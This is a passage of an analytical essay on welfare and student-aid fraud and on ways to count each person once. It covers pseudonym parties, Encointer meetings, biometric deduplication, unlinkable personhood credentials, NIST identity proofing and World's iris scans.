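The U.S. Department of Education reports much smaller amounts for what it actually paid out. An earlier 2025 release gives a total of nearly $90 million. Of that, more than $30 million went to dead people over three years. About $10 million was lent improperly while an automatic check of students' records was switched off. The department says this check catches problems such as a student having used up a lifetime grant limit. Nearly $40 million in loans and another $6 million in grants went to applicants whom the department linked to suspected identity fraud.

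The December announcement attributes the same total, more than $40 million, to "companies using bots disguised as fake students". The earlier release does not mention bots, and its only item of that size is the money tied to suspected identity fraud. The department seems to have relabelled a figure for identity fraud as bot fraud, perhaps based on later findings that it hasn't published. Until it publishes such findings, the $40 million is poor evidence for how much AI agents have stolen.

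The true loss may well be higher than any of these numbers. One Nevada college reported losing over $7 million in a single semester, according to an article by the Institute for College Access and Success that a congressman entered in the Congressional Record (2026). According to the same article, California lost more than $11 million from roughly 900,000 fraudulent college applications in 2024, which is very small next to total aid. In June, Education Secretary Linda McMahon spoke of billions of dollars stolen (U.S. Department of Education, *U.S. Secretary of Education Linda McMahon Issues Statement*), but neither her department nor the FBI has documented anything near that.

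Almost a third of applications to California's community colleges in 2024 were fraudulent. Besides taking money, fake students fill seats in classes that real students need, according to a finance expert Blake quotes. ABC News reported that a cybersecurity worker in Wisconsin learned from an investigator that someone had enrolled him in college and applied for about $10,000 in loans in his name.

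#### Software, hired writers and straw students

Software makes the scheme cheaper. Blake reports that an automated system can submit an application within seconds, which used to take a person 20 to 30 minutes. At 25 minutes of typing each, the FBI's 830,000 accounts would have taken about 346,000 hours, or 170 people working full time for a year. A gang can use people for that work, but few would bother for $157 a time.

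In October 2026 the Justice Department charged five people with conspiring with foreign nationals to take a combined $2.9 million, according to ABC News' *Feds charge 5 people as part of alleged sprawling 'ghost students' probe* (2026). Prosecutors allege that such schemes used AI to enrol fake students and complete their coursework, according to Slashdot's summary, *Thousands of 'Ghost Students' Use AI to Steal Millions In Student Loans* (2026). Mwakilishi reports that Kenyan academic writers attended the online classes and did the assignments for small fees. Both accounts could be true of different gangs, or of the same gang in different years, but nobody has published a count that separates the AI coursework from the paid human work.

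Older cases show that the fraud needs little technology. The inspector general describes a woman in Detroit who ran a ring from 2015 to 2025 that targeted more than $3 million. She filed aid applications for more than 80 people who had no intention of studying, and did their online coursework, often for several students at once. These people, whom investigators call straw students, knew about the scheme and gave her part of the money. Another ring leader, in North Carolina, recruited about 80 straw students and targeted about $5 million. A third ring, in Michigan, filed for more than 1,200 people at over 100 schools, targeted about $16 million, and sometimes brought the straw students along to withdraw the cash.

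A straw student can easily pass an in-person check because she shows her own face and driving licence. The college has no reason to suspect her until someone else starts doing her coursework. The three rings that relied on recruited people targeted about $24 million in total. A Wisconsin ring that used the identities of nearly 300 people without their consent, some of them in prison, targeted less than $1 million. These figures surely exaggerate the role of straw students in the fraud as a whole, since American investigators can find accomplices at home much more easily than gangs abroad. But requiring a visit to the financial aid office would not have stopped some of the largest known rings.

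The visit would work much better against gangs abroad. A man in Kenya with 500 stolen identities would have to hire people in Nebraska to go to a desk with forged papers and impersonate 500 Americans. The case against one of the five defendants suggests that recruiting helpers can be risky. Prosecutors say he enrolled fake students for two brothers in Kenya and sent the brothers up to 70% of the proceeds, and his roommate reported him to the authorities after he allegedly tried to recruit the roommate. He has pleaded not guilty.

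Applications made in the names of dead people are a simpler problem. A visit would have exposed most of them, and so would a comparison with death records. The department has now strengthened that comparison, which requires nothing from living applicants.

#### The screening of 2026 and the bill in Congress

The department moved further away from requiring visits in April 2026. Its application form now scores every applicant for fraud risk as they complete it, and those above a certain score must show government identification before they can receive aid, according to the U.S. Department of Education. They must also pass a live camera check, according to Bloomberg Government's *Education Department Initiates Student Aid Fraud Detection Tool* (2026). As a result, colleges no longer have to ask every new student for identity documents, and flagged applicants can prove their identity from home.

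The department forecast that the effort would save over $1 billion in this year's application cycle. It says the system blocked $60 million in the first two weeks and more than $100 million by June 10. These figures are again projections of what applicants would have received. A one-time review of forms submitted earlier in the year may have raised the early totals.

The No Aid for Ghost Students Act would write this kind of screening into law by requiring the department to screen every application and barring colleges from paying a flagged applicant until they have confirmed the applicant's identity. The House passed it 249 to 172 on June 10, 2026, and it was still before Congress at the end of November, Blake reports. The bill's start date, October 1, has already gone by.

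The bill doesn't require anybody to appear in person, despite its name and the speeches about it. The text in the Congressional Record lets a college choose an in-person check, a live video call or any process that meets NIST's second assurance level, which can be wholly online. The education secretary could approve other methods of equal strength.

Opponents in the House were mainly concerned about people being flagged by mistake. Representative Menefee of Texas objected that the bill set no deadline for clearing a student, no appeals process and no standard of accuracy. Representative Scott of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the education committee, said that the April system was still being tested and that Congress had seen no meaningful evidence of how well it worked. Its supporters answered that most applicants now hear back immediately and that there was no evidence it singled out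 particular groups. The bill would require a yearly evaluation, but only from October 2027. It would be sensible to publish one sooner and include the number of flagged applicants who turned out to be genuine, because neither side can show that it is right without that number.

### Universal Credit without the interview

Britain comes closest to a test of what happens when officials stop meeting claimants, because new Universal Credit claimants had normally taken their documents to an interview at a jobcentre. In March 2020, as nearly a million people applied in two weeks, DWP suspended face-to-face appointments and accepted much of what claimants told it by phone or online.

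According to DWP's yearly fraud and error statistics, overpayments in Universal Credit rose from 9.4% of spending (about £1.7 billion) in 2019–20 to 14.5% (about £5.5 billion) in 2020–21. About half of the £3.8 billion increase came from spending on the benefit, which roughly doubled. Had the rate stayed at 9.4%, overpayments in 2020–21 would have been about £3.6 billion, so the higher rate accounts for about £1.9 billion.

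Missing interviews can't explain all of that £1.9 billion. DWP relaxed other checks at the same time, including those on documents, and many of the new claimants were self-employed or had savings, which made their circumstances harder to verify than those of an employee with a payslip. An interview may stop some false claims, since a claimant might hesitate if she had to hand bank statements to an official. But officials find the savings by reading the statements, which she could send by post.

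The rate also did not drop when jobcentres reopened in spring 2021, and was 14.7% in 2021–22. People who had never been interviewed were still on the rolls, so this does not show that interviews are useless. It suggests that letting claims through unchecked does damage for years, and that resuming in-person interviews for new applicants repairs only part of it. American states made a similar mistake when they exempted continuing claims.

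Face-to-face checks had not kept organised fraud out before the pandemic. Between October 2016 and May 2021, a gang of five in London took about £54 million in Universal Credit, which the Crown Prosecution Service described as the largest benefit fraud ever prosecuted in England and Wales. For more than three of those years, claimants normally had to attend an interview at a jobcentre. The gang submitted thousands of claims, some for real people and some with hijacked identities, and supported them with forged tenancy agreements, payslips and letters from landlords and employers. It relied mainly on false paperwork about eligibility and did not use generative AI.

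### Losses that a visit would not have stopped

An identity check does not address most benefit fraud in Britain, because undeclared earnings and savings and the other causes that GB News listed make up over 60% of it. Even if requiring physical presence stopped all the rest, which it wouldn't, it would prevent less than 40% of the fraud.

American unemployment insurance has no equally clear split. The Congressional Research Service notes that the estimated rate of improper payments was above 10% in 15 of the previous 19 years, so the problem long predated the fraud of 2020. Comparing GAO's fraud estimate with the inspector general's $191 billion of improper payments suggests that between 29% and 48% of the improper payments were not fraud, though the comparison is rough because the two totals cover slightly different periods. These were mistakes by claimants, employers and clerks, and the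 claimants who made them were real people.

The debit card study also found a group of cards that received large benefits and wages in the same month. Their owners may have been working while claiming to be unemployed. Identity checks don't test for that, and payments outside the suspicious groups did not fall significantly when the checks began. A wage record can reveal this in seconds, whether or not the claimant has ever been to the office.

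Some of the largest frauds don't involve the beneficiary, because the money goes to a company that provides a service. During the pandemic, the Justice Department indicted 47 people for taking $250 million from child nutrition programs by billing for meals they never served, according to NTV Kenya's *How US citizens linked to Covid relief fraud bought property in Kenya*. That is nearly twice the total that the FBI says ghost students have stolen. No child had to claim anything, so requiring children or parents to appear at an office would not have prevented the fraud. An inspector who visited the serving sites at lunchtime would have seen that there was no food.

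Paperwork can also work against this sort of fraud. Khetan and colleagues cite research by Eliason, League and colleagues, who found that requiring paperwork before payment was effective at eliminating fraud by ambulance companies that billed the US government for unnecessary rides.

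## Counting each person once

A verifier can count each person once only by seeing all the claimants at the same moment or recognizing those who have come before. Premise 3 of the argument for presence was that a verifier can count each person once because a body is in one place at a time. That is true of bodies, but the same person can come back later. Office visits would have slowed down whoever filed hundreds of unemployment claims from one internet address, but no clerk would have known that the same person kept coming back.

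### Why everyone has to come at once

Computer scientists were studying this problem by 2002, when Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* distinguished entities, the real participants in a network, from identities, the names under which they appear. A computer on a network receives only messages, so it can see ten identities without knowing whether they belong to ten entities or one. It can ask an authority that has already checked the participants. Without one, it has to set a task that one entity could not do for two identities, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time a machine needs for one.

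Douceur proved four results about tasks of this kind.

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants. If the test has to let in an old phone, a server 1,000 times as fast can pass as 1,000 old phones.
- If the checker tests identities at different times, an attacker can create as many as he likes. He passes a test, gets his computing power back and uses it again for the next name.
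- If the checker accepts anyone for whom q accepted identities vouch, then q attackers working together can vouch for any number of invented participants.
- If honest checkers test newcomers at different times and accept one another's word, even the weakest attacker can obtain |C|/q identities, rounded down, where |C| is the number of checkers. With 100 checkers and three vouchers needed, he gets 33.

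He concluded that a large network without an authority would need participants with nearly equal resources and would have to test them all at the same moment. He thought neither condition was realistic for computers.

Human bodies meet the proof's condition of equal resources (ρ = 1), because a billionaire and a pensioner have one each. Someone with money can still hire 50 people to attend, but has to pay all 50.

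Physical presence can be reused, though, just as computing speed can, because a person who leaves a room is free to appear again. An office that sees people one after another can therefore count the same person more than once, as can a computer that tests identities one after another. Douceur found a partial solution for tests of storage. A checker can give each identity a large file of random data to keep and repeatedly ask for pieces of it, so the attacker can't reuse the space for another identity.

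A residence requirement is a little like the storage test, since a person must keep being physically present for as long as the payments last. Cheongyang County makes claimants spend at least three days a week there. But that doesn't prove each claimant is unique, because one person could spend three days a week in each of two counties. Only the population register, which lists him at one address, stops him from claiming in both.

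The results on vouching also apply to people. *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) describes a system for paying a basic income in digital money. Existing members certify new ones, under rules about the pattern and timing of the certificates. Ford objects that such networks can slowly fill with false identities, because one person can deal with separate circles of real people under separate names. The same problem arises when computers do the checking without coordinating with each other.

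The model in Douceur's proof leaves out direct physical links between participants, because he regarded such a link as a kind of centrally supplied identification. The proof therefore doesn't apply to people who can see each other in one room, and they can count everyone present. People who were not there, such as those in another town, have to rely on messages about the count, so they face the problem the proof describes.

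### How a pseudonym party works

Ford and Strauss (2008), in *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms*, proposed a way to count people without asking who they are. They wanted websites to be able to ban a vandal who uses a false name. Normally he can open a new account within minutes. If each person could have only one account, the ban would last and other users could keep their false names.

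They suggested a yearly Pseudonym Day, when local groups would hold parties and give each guest a paper certificate with a login name and password. A hand stamp that took a few days to wear off would stop people from collecting a second certificate. In his 2020 paper, Ford relies on closed doors instead. For an event with hundreds of people, the procedure is as follows.

1. Each attendee's phone creates a secret key and a matching public code, which it can display as a QR code.
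2. People gather in a lobby or a roped-off area before an announced deadline.
3. At the deadline, the organizers close every entrance. People may leave, but nobody may come in.
4. Attendees go out one at a time. An organizer scans one code per person, and a screen shows the list and the running count.
5. The organizers publish the list of codes, and anyone who was there or has seen a film of the event can compare its length with the number of people.
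6. The tokens expire when the next party takes place.

The deadline stops people from collecting a token and then rejoining the queue, and the published list stops organizers from making spare tokens for themselves. Tokens must expire because nothing links the ones a person gets at different parties. If parties took place every month and tokens lasted a year, a regular guest could hold twelve valid tokens at once.

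At a party of 20 or 30 people, everyone can watch the scanning, so Ford omits the lobby. One organizer scans the codes and sends the list to all the phones, and each attendee signs it if it has the right number of codes. For thousands of people, he would add barriers, guards, several exit lines and many cameras.

*Proof-of-Personhood*, a 2017 design for a digital currency by Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, uses both a closed door and an ink stamp. Observers, whom the organizers choose through a separate process, film the event. Several servers, each run by a different organizer, then sign a record containing the attendees' codes and a short number that would change if anybody edited the film. Attendees have to trust only that at least one organizer and one server are honest. A website that accepts the tokens can tell whether somebody has already used the same token there.

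The security of the procedure depends on how accurately people can count. Ford asks that the list match the crowd "closely if not exactly". If the people checking a film of 500 attendees can be wrong by 1%, dishonest organizers can add five extra tokens without being caught. Across 50 million people, the same 1% would allow half a million extra tokens. The running count on the screen helps a lot, because a witness then only has to notice a scan with nobody in front of the scanner.

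Such a party would be practical for a county. If each scan takes five seconds and Cheongyang splits its 24,330 residents among 50 halls, one exit line per hall would clear in about 40 minutes. Ford and Strauss expected costs like those of elections, which a 2006 UN study put at $1–3 per voter in developed countries. A monthly party at $3 per person would cost Cheongyang about $876,000 a year, or 3% of the payments it protects. Prices have risen since 2006, and the estimate excludes the value of residents' time.

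But the procedure is strict about time. Ford and Strauss asked what should happen to people who are ill on the day or hear about the scheme just after a party, and left the question open. Ford later suggested that people who had to work during the event could wear a tracking device and have witnesses confirm their location. This would work for counting, because someone who is provably elsewhere cannot be in any of the lobbies.

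### Many towns at the same moment

If ten towns hold parties on ten different days and accept each other's tokens, one person can attend them all and collect ten tokens. Ford therefore requires all events in a federation, a group of organizers who recognize each other's tokens, to close their doors at the same instant, because no one can be inside two lobbies at that moment.

Holding the events at the same time is easy within one country, but across the world, noon in one place is three in the morning in another. Ford suggests that organisers either change the hour from one event to the next, so that everybody can attend some parties at a convenient time, or divide the globe into about three federations of eight time zones each and accept that people near a border can get tokens from both sides. Ford (2026) still favours the lobby and a few such federations in *Democratic Voting in DAOs*,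 a talk about online organisations that vote by blockchain. He also keeps the privacy booth from his 2020 paper, where attendees receive real and decoy credentials so that a vote-buyer cannot tell which kind he has bought.

With three federations, a person could get a second token for the price of a train ticket near a border or an air fare elsewhere. Whether that is enough to deter people depends on what the token is worth. Few people would fly to another continent for one extra vote in an online poll. But *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2020), a review of ways to prove personhood, notes that some voting systems reward people for splitting their votes among several accounts. In quadratic voting, for example, casting n votes takes n² credits, so a person with 100 credits can cast 10 votes from one account or 100 votes by putting one credit in each of 100 accounts. Under such a rule, even a few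 duplicate tokens are valuable.

Dishonest organizers are a more serious problem than travellers. Ford and Strauss saw that a federation has to keep organizers as well as guests honest, since a corrupt group could issue more certificates than it had visitors. Generative AI has made this easier, because a group could invent a party that never took place and publish convincing videos of it from several angles.

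Ford's main defence is to make sure outsiders attend every event. Some will happen to be travelling. For the rest, he proposes a secret lottery among people who normally attend parties elsewhere. The federation asks the winners to go to a randomly chosen party, pays them a modest amount based on distance, and has them keep quiet until the party is over. They then prove they were official witnesses and publish what they saw and filmed. Organizers who want to fake a party have to forge the films and also bribe or threaten nearly every stranger who turns up.

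Suppose a lottery sends witnesses to one event in ten, chosen at random each month, and a witness always exposes a fake. Organizers who hold a fake party every month would have a 28% chance of going a year undetected, and on average would get away with nine parties before being caught. If they invented 500 guests for each party and each token carried Cheongyang's monthly payment of $98, they would collect roughly $441,000. Witnessing one event in ten may be enough for an online discussion forum, but for welfare payments the federation would need a witness at nearly every event or a way to recover the money.

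The lottery also has to be protected from corruption. If the corrupt groups already hold a fifth of the tokens in the draw, about a fifth of the witnesses will work for them, and a fake party's chance of surviving a year rises from 28% to 37%. Everyone also has to trust whoever runs the draw to keep the winners' names secret. A federation can spread this trust among several organizers but cannot remove the need for it.

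### Trials in Hamburg, Zurich and Dar es Salaam

Few people have attended events like these. 33C3 Public Wiki's *PoParty* (2016) lists a one-hour party on December 29, 2016, at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg. In *PoP-parties*, Nordberg (2017) asked a mailing list how it had gone, and Philipp Jovanovic, one of Borge's co-authors, recalled hearing from a colleague that around 30 people took part. They all received tokens to vote for or against the conference's talks in a simple online application. C4DT's *Proof of personhood*, a listing by a research centre at the Swiss university where Ford works, now marks the centre's support for the project as inactive.

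The party in Hamburg had thirty people, few enough that everyone could watch the scanning, so we can learn little from it about scanning larger crowds. The prize was also too small to tempt anyone to cheat.

Encointer, a Swiss project, lets communities run their own digital currencies and pays a small basic income to each person who attends a regular meeting. In *Encointer*, Brenzikofer (2019) replaces the crowd in the lobby with groups of three to 12 people. A day before the meeting, software assigns participants at random to groups and places. They meet when the sun is highest, each person records in a phone app how many people are present, and they sign one another's attendance claims. The system pays only people whose count matches the majority's and who have signatures from nearly all the established members of the group.

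Brenzikofer expects this to be secure if most of the established participants at each meeting are honest, though he offers no formal proof. Random assignment makes an honest majority plausible. Suppose 100,000 people meet in groups of ten and a fifth of them are conspirators. If people could choose their own groups, the conspirators could place six members in each of 3,333 groups and outvote the other four. When the software assigns groups at random, conspirators get six or more members in only about 0.6% of them, or 64. In those groups they could sign for accomplices who stayed at home. They could also hold the meeting by video, since nobody outside a group sees whether it met in person.

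Holding every meeting at local solar noon keeps people from using time zones to attend two. Noon moves west at about 1,670 kilometres an hour along the equator and about 1,130 at the latitude of Zurich, which is faster than an airliner, so nobody can attend one meeting and fly west in time for the next. The method can fail across the date line. Noon in Sydney comes 17 to 19 hours before noon on the same date in Los Angeles, and the flight takes about 14, so a traveller could attend both.

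One person attending two meetings in the same neighbourhood is a bigger worry. Encointer rejects latecomers, and Brenzikofer sets the time limit by dividing the shortest distance between two meeting places by 300 kilometres an hour. If the places are a kilometre apart, participants have 12 seconds to announce themselves. He calculates that if everybody in central Manila took part, groups would be about 15 metres apart, leaving them less than a fifth of a second. In crowded places, people would have to notice that a neighbour keeps disappearing. Encointer concedes this in a later proposal for conferences, where groups would meet side by side and somebody might attend two by claiming to have been in the toilet.

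That proposal would replace the attendance badges that some conferences give to anyone who scans a code on the main screen. One person can photograph the code and send it to friends at home, who then have proof of attendance. Encointer would also make event hosts put down a deposit that grows with attendance, and would return it only after enough outside witnesses had confirmed the event. The deposit could cover losses from fake parties that the lottery was slow to find.

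Encointer grows slowly because it limits newcomers. To stop an attacker from flooding the system with invented participants, Brenzikofer lets people without a record of attendance make up at most a quarter of each meeting, so membership can grow by no more than a third each time. Starting from 12 founders, reaching a million people would take about 40 meetings, or four and a half years at his proposed interval of 41 days. Reaching all 24,330 residents of Cheongyang would take 27 meetings, or about three years, which is longer than the two-year pilot.

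Brenzikofer, who posts his notes as brenzi, had reported by 2023 that several hundred people had used the system, including a community in Zurich. In September 2023, Encointer and two partners launched a currency named Nyota in Dar es Salaam. In *Creating a Local Means of Exchange for African Entrepreneurs* (2026), El Bay and Mwaselela, who lead Encointer's operations and the Nyota community, count more than 100 participants and 60 active entrepreneurs. Members can attend a gathering every ten days, and each time they receive 5 Nyota, worth about $2 in local trade, and about 50 cents in a cryptocurrency that they can exchange for Tanzanian shillings.

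In a funding request for the first half of 2025, Encointer also reports more than 100 "active reputables", presumably people whose recent attendance the system has confirmed, and a new community in Zaria, Nigeria. These are totals, and fewer people may come to an ordinary gathering.

The Nyota figures show that people will keep turning up for a payment of about $2.50, which some of them regard as close to a day's basic budget, but not how the system would cope with an attack. A second identity would earn about $91 a year, and its owner would have to be in two places every ten days to collect it. The community's chairwoman also hosts regular gatherings in her home. If those are the meetings that release the currency, members do not go to randomly chosen places as they would in the 2019 design. That may not matter much with 100 members, since neighbours would probably recognize a woman who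 came twice under two names, but it would matter in a city of a million strangers.

There appears to be no record of anyone running a federation of simultaneous parties with secret witnesses, so that part of the argument still rests on reasoning alone.

### A desk that stays open

Most public offices will not ask a whole county to gather at noon. They would rather open a desk on weekdays and let people come when it suits them, so they need a way to tell who has already come.

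Marking people with ink is the simplest way to count each person once. Ford and Strauss's hand stamp was meant for a single party, but an office could open for three days a month and use a stamp that takes a week to wear off. This would count each person once that month without keeping records. It fails if people can scrub the ink off, and it would not work for an office that is open all year.

A population register lasts longer. If the state already holds exactly one record for each person, with a photograph, the clerk compares the claimant with that record and marks it as paid. The face-matching software makes only one comparison, so a modest error rate is tolerable. The count is only as accurate as the register, however, and a man with two sets of genuine papers, each with his own photograph, will be paid twice.

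An office that cannot rely on a register has to compare bodies. In deduplication, software compares a newcomer's fingerprints, face or irises with those of everyone who enrolled earlier and raises an alarm if it finds a match. The difficulty is the number of comparisons. Let f be the chance that the software wrongly matches two different people in one comparison, and N the number of people already enrolled. If errors are independent, the chance that an honest newcomer matches somebody is

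1 − (1 − f)^N, which is close to 1 − e^(−N × f).

With 50 million people enrolled, roughly the population of South Korea, and a false-match rate of one in a billion, N × f is 0.05, and a new applicant has a 4.9% chance of being falsely matched to someone already enrolled. With a rate of one in a trillion, the chance falls to 0.005%.

| People enrolled | One false match in a million comparisons | One in a billion | One in a trillion |
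|---|---|---|---|
| 24,330 (Cheongyang) | 2.4% | 0.002% | 0.000002% |
| 50 million | Nearly 100% | 4.9% | 0.005% |
| 1 billion | 100% | 63% | 0.1% |

Software that works for a county can fail for a nation, because each newcomer must be compared with everyone already enrolled. Ford notes that India's biometric system has enrolled over a billion people. At that size, software that errs once in a billion comparisons would wrongly flag most newcomers as duplicates.

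False match rates as low as one in a trillion are possible in principle if the office combines several traits. Two traits that each produce one false match in a million comparisons would together produce one in a trillion if their errors were unrelated. Real errors tend to cluster, for instance among identical twins and people whose work has worn down their fingertips, so multiplying the rates probably understates the error rate for some people and overstates it for others.

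Building the register from scratch requires comparing every pair of people. For 50 million people, that is about 1.25 quadrillion comparisons. An error rate of one in a billion would produce 1.25 million false matches. If a clerk needs 15 minutes to resolve each one, about 150 clerks would need a year to clear them. An error rate of one in a trillion would produce only 1,250 false matches, which one clerk could clear in two months.

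False alarms also make real cheats harder to catch. Suppose 100,000 people apply in a year to a program with 50 million already enrolled, and 100 of them are trying to enrol a second time. The software catches 98 of them. If it makes one false match per billion comparisons, it also flags about 4,900 honest applicants, so only 2% of the alarms are genuine, and a tired clerk may start to approve flagged applicants without checking them. At one per trillion, it flags about five honest applicants, and 95% of the alarms are genuine. An office could reduce false alarms by requiring a closer match, but it would then miss more of the people trying to enrol again.

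An error at a pseudonym party lasts only until the tokens expire, whereas someone who gets into a register twice collects two payments until caught. The register also holds fingerprints and faces, which people cannot replace if thieves copy them, while the party's organizers hold only a list of random codes. But people can come to register on any day, and an employee can look into a complaint. The register is much more practical for a monthly payment to people the state already knows. The party makes more sense for an online community with no state behind it, or for people with good reason to fear being listed by name.

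### The Ghost Trilemma

Mukherjee and Schmitt (2023) argue that a system with no central authority cannot verify a user's sentience, location and uniqueness at the same time, a more general obstacle that they call the Ghost Trilemma. Sentience means in practice that the user is a human being and not a bot. Location means that the user is physically where he says he is at the time of the check. Uniqueness means that the user is not sharing or faking credentials. This is broader than not having claimed before, because it also rules out lending a password to a friend, which is a question of control.

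They start with how software can check each property. A program can estimate where a device is by sending it a signal and timing the reply, since signals travel at a known speed. It can test whether a person is there by asking something that takes thought. But the two tests conflict, because people need at least a fifth of a second to react, and in that time a signal in a glass fibre could travel to the other side of the world and back. A reply fast enough to give a location therefore shows only where a machine is, and a reply slow enough to come from a person could have come from anywhere. To stop people from sharing credentials, a service could hand out devices that nobody can copy, but then everyone has to trust the manufacturer. It could instead tie each credential to a sum of money that the owner would lose by revealing it. That needs a shared ledger, which the participants have to agree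 on without knowing who they all are.

Mukherjee and Schmitt describe their proof as a sketch and concede that a full one may be difficult because it involves human beings. Their account of timing seems convincing, but their claim that the difficulty arises only when all three properties are combined is less convincing. Douceur had already shown that a remote system without an authority cannot tell whether its participants are distinct, except under unrealistic conditions, and Mukherjee and Schmitt also say that uniqueness alone is hard to establish without a central authority. If uniqueness is already unattainable, requiring the other two properties as well does not create a choice among the three.

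A pseudonym party can count each person once without a government taking part. Everybody in the lobby can see that the others are human, where they are, and that each goes through the exit once. This works because people in a room are not limited to messages, and because they agreed on a time and place beforehand, which is a small amount of central coordination. A website in another country can't see any of this and has to rely on the organizers' list, the films and the word of the witnesses.

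The counterexample also works only while the guests are in the hall. Once they go home, any of them can give his token to somebody else or let a program use it, and the website can't check where he is or whether he is at the keyboard. So the trilemma holds up fairly well as a claim about checking strangers continuously over the internet, but it fails as an objection to a roll-call in a hall.

It hardly applies to Cheongyang, where the welfare office and population register act as a central authority. The clerk can see the claimant, knows where he is and can look up whether he has already been paid. But she knows all this only while he is at the desk, and an AI agent could be spending his gift certificates by the evening.

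## Credentials issued in person and used online

A welfare office doesn't want to see everyone in person for each monthly payment, nor does a discussion forum for each daily post. The visit therefore has to give people a credential they can use later from home, such as a card, a password or a key stored on a phone. Any of these shows only that somebody once came in, so the value of an in-person rule depends heavily on what the issuer does between visits.

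### How a personhood credential works

Adler and colleagues set two requirements for a personhood credential. First, each issuer must give a person at most one credential and limit the damage from theft or transfer, for example with expiry dates. Second, the holder's uses must be unlinkable, so that the issuer and websites cannot trace her from one site to another even if they pool their records. A website learns only that she holds a valid credential and, if she agrees, that she has not used it there before.

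As with a digital driving licence, the holder need not make a new office visit, because an issuer can accept a passport that the holder once obtained in person. After that, the design relies on AI being unable to break advanced cryptography. Adler and colleagues judged in 2024 that AI could not do so, but an issuer would be wise to plan for replacing its codes if that changes.

Suppose a woman uses her credential on a forum and then on a concert ticket site. In a typical design, the steps are as follows.

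1. She goes to an office, where a clerk checks her documents and confirms that she has no credential from that office. Her phone creates a long secret number, s, and the office signs it digitally without seeing it.
2. Her phone stores the secret and the signature. The office keeps little more than a note that she has had her credential.
3. When she joins the forum, her phone puts s and the forum's name through a one-way function, H, to make a pseudonym, H(s, forum). It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the forum that the pseudonym comes from a signed secret without revealing the secret. If she tries to open a second account, her phone produces the same pseudonym and the forum can refuse.
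4. When she buys a ticket, her phone computes H(s, ticket site). The two pseudonyms look unrelated, so the sites cannot tell that they have the same customer.
5. The signature carries an expiry date, after which her phone can no longer produce a valid proof.
6. She renews the credential by going back to the office or by showing that she still has the passport.

If the office signs a new secret at each renewal, all the holder's pseudonyms change, and a vandal banned from a forum can return under a new one. A holder whose old credential has not yet expired can also claim benefits twice. The office can avoid both problems by signing the same secret again, but this does not work for someone who has lost the phone that stored it.

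Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single one has too much power and people can choose whom to trust. This works for a forum, where a person with three accounts does little harm, but a program that pays each person one share and accepts five issuers could pay the same person five times. To prevent this, the program has to pick one issuer or make the issuers compare their lists, which weakens the privacy that having several was meant to provide.

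Unlinkability can also hide fraud. The reused phone number in Burris's testimony stands out mainly when somebody compares applications from many states. If a thief used one stolen personhood credential in 25 states, each state would see a different pseudonym and nobody would notice the pattern, although the thief would get only one claim from each state. The argument for accepting this is that linkable credentials would be worse for honest users. *Preventing Abuse of Digital Credentials* (2025), from the web standards body W3C, warns that digital identity creates many opportunities for abuse, especially where legal names are involved. Unlinkability gives only limited protection, because websites can still track people through their browsers and a program that pays money needs an account to send it to.

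*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) defines requirements like these formally, so that protocols can be proved to meet them. It uses "ideal functionalities", which describe an imaginary, perfectly honest intermediary that does exactly the job required. A real protocol is secure if an attacker can do nothing against it that would not also be possible against the imaginary intermediary. The definitions cover Sybil resistance, authenticated personhood and unlinkability, and the paper gives efficient protocols that meet them. Authorities issue the personhood credentials, which can carry attributes such as age or membership of an institution. People who have dealt with one another also issue "relationship credentials" that vouch for reputation.

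A resident of Cheongyang could use the attributes to prove that she lives in the county without giving her name. But the framework assumes that authorities can be trusted, so if a clerk enrols someone twice, that person has two valid credentials.

### What an attended visit adds to a government check

Most benefit offices need to know who the claimant is, so they use ordinary identity proofing, which ends with an account in the claimant's name. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* sets out the requirements for each of three levels of proofing.

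| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where | Online or on site | Online or on site | On site, with an official attending |
| Evidence | One piece, which may be only "fair" | One "fair" and one "strong", two "strong", or one "superior" | Same as level 2 |
| Biometric sample | Optional | Optional | Required, and the agency keeps it |
| Login device | Can be set up remotely | Can be set up remotely | Set up or handed over on site |

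"Superior" evidence has a digital signature that software can check. Levels 2 and 3 ask for the same documents, but the visit gives the agency more control over how it collects the evidence. The official must ensure that the fingerprint or other sample comes from the applicant, and must look for materials such as putty or glue. If the applicant collects the login device on another day, the agency must first compare her with the stored sample. Sending the device by post offers no such assurance, because anybody at the address can open the envelope.

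If the official appears on a kiosk screen, the agency must control the kiosk, guard it against tampering and be able to see everything the applicant does. An impostor can feed generated video into his own phone at home much more easily than into the agency's camera. A kiosk in a village library might therefore provide most of the security of an office visit with a much shorter journey.

NIST requires officials to learn the signs of coercion for both video calls and in-person visits. Coercion is probably easier to spot in person, since a video call shows the applicant but may not show someone standing behind the phone.

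NIST also accepts a cheaper substitute at level 2. The agency can mail a code to an address it has confirmed with an authoritative source, and the applicant sends the code back. NIST considers this a reasonable deterrent to large-scale attacks because it slows attackers down, but warns that relatives can intercept the letter and thieves can have mail forwarded. Someone filing 5,000 false claims would need to intercept 5,000 letters. For a program threatened mainly by software filing in bulk, this may achieve much of what a visit would, without requiring anyone to travel.

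### World's iris scans

World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, issues a credential based only on a person's body. The person visits an Orb, a spherical device that photographs her face and irises. According to TokenPost, the system turns the images into an identifier, deletes them and spreads anonymized fragments across a network that checks whether she has registered before. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, adds that a signed copy of the face image stays on her phone. A national register also needs to check for duplicates, but World uses a machine instead of a clerk and doesn't attach a name.

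About 17.9 million people had signed up for World by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). In July Eightco (2026), an investor in the project, reported that more than 18 million people had been verified at an Orb, out of more than 39 million who had joined the network. It also reported more than 475 million proofs since the launch. The company's own figure in April was 150 million uses, according to Biometric Update's *World targets central IDV AI agent management role with selfie biometrics*. Either use tripled in three months while enrollment barely grew, or the figures for proofs and uses count different things.

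The gap between 39 million and 18 million matters to anyone relying on World to limit each person to one share. The World ID app is available in more than 150 countries, but only its "Proof of Human" requires an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026). The app's "Proof of Presence", despite its name, is a quick check on the phone.

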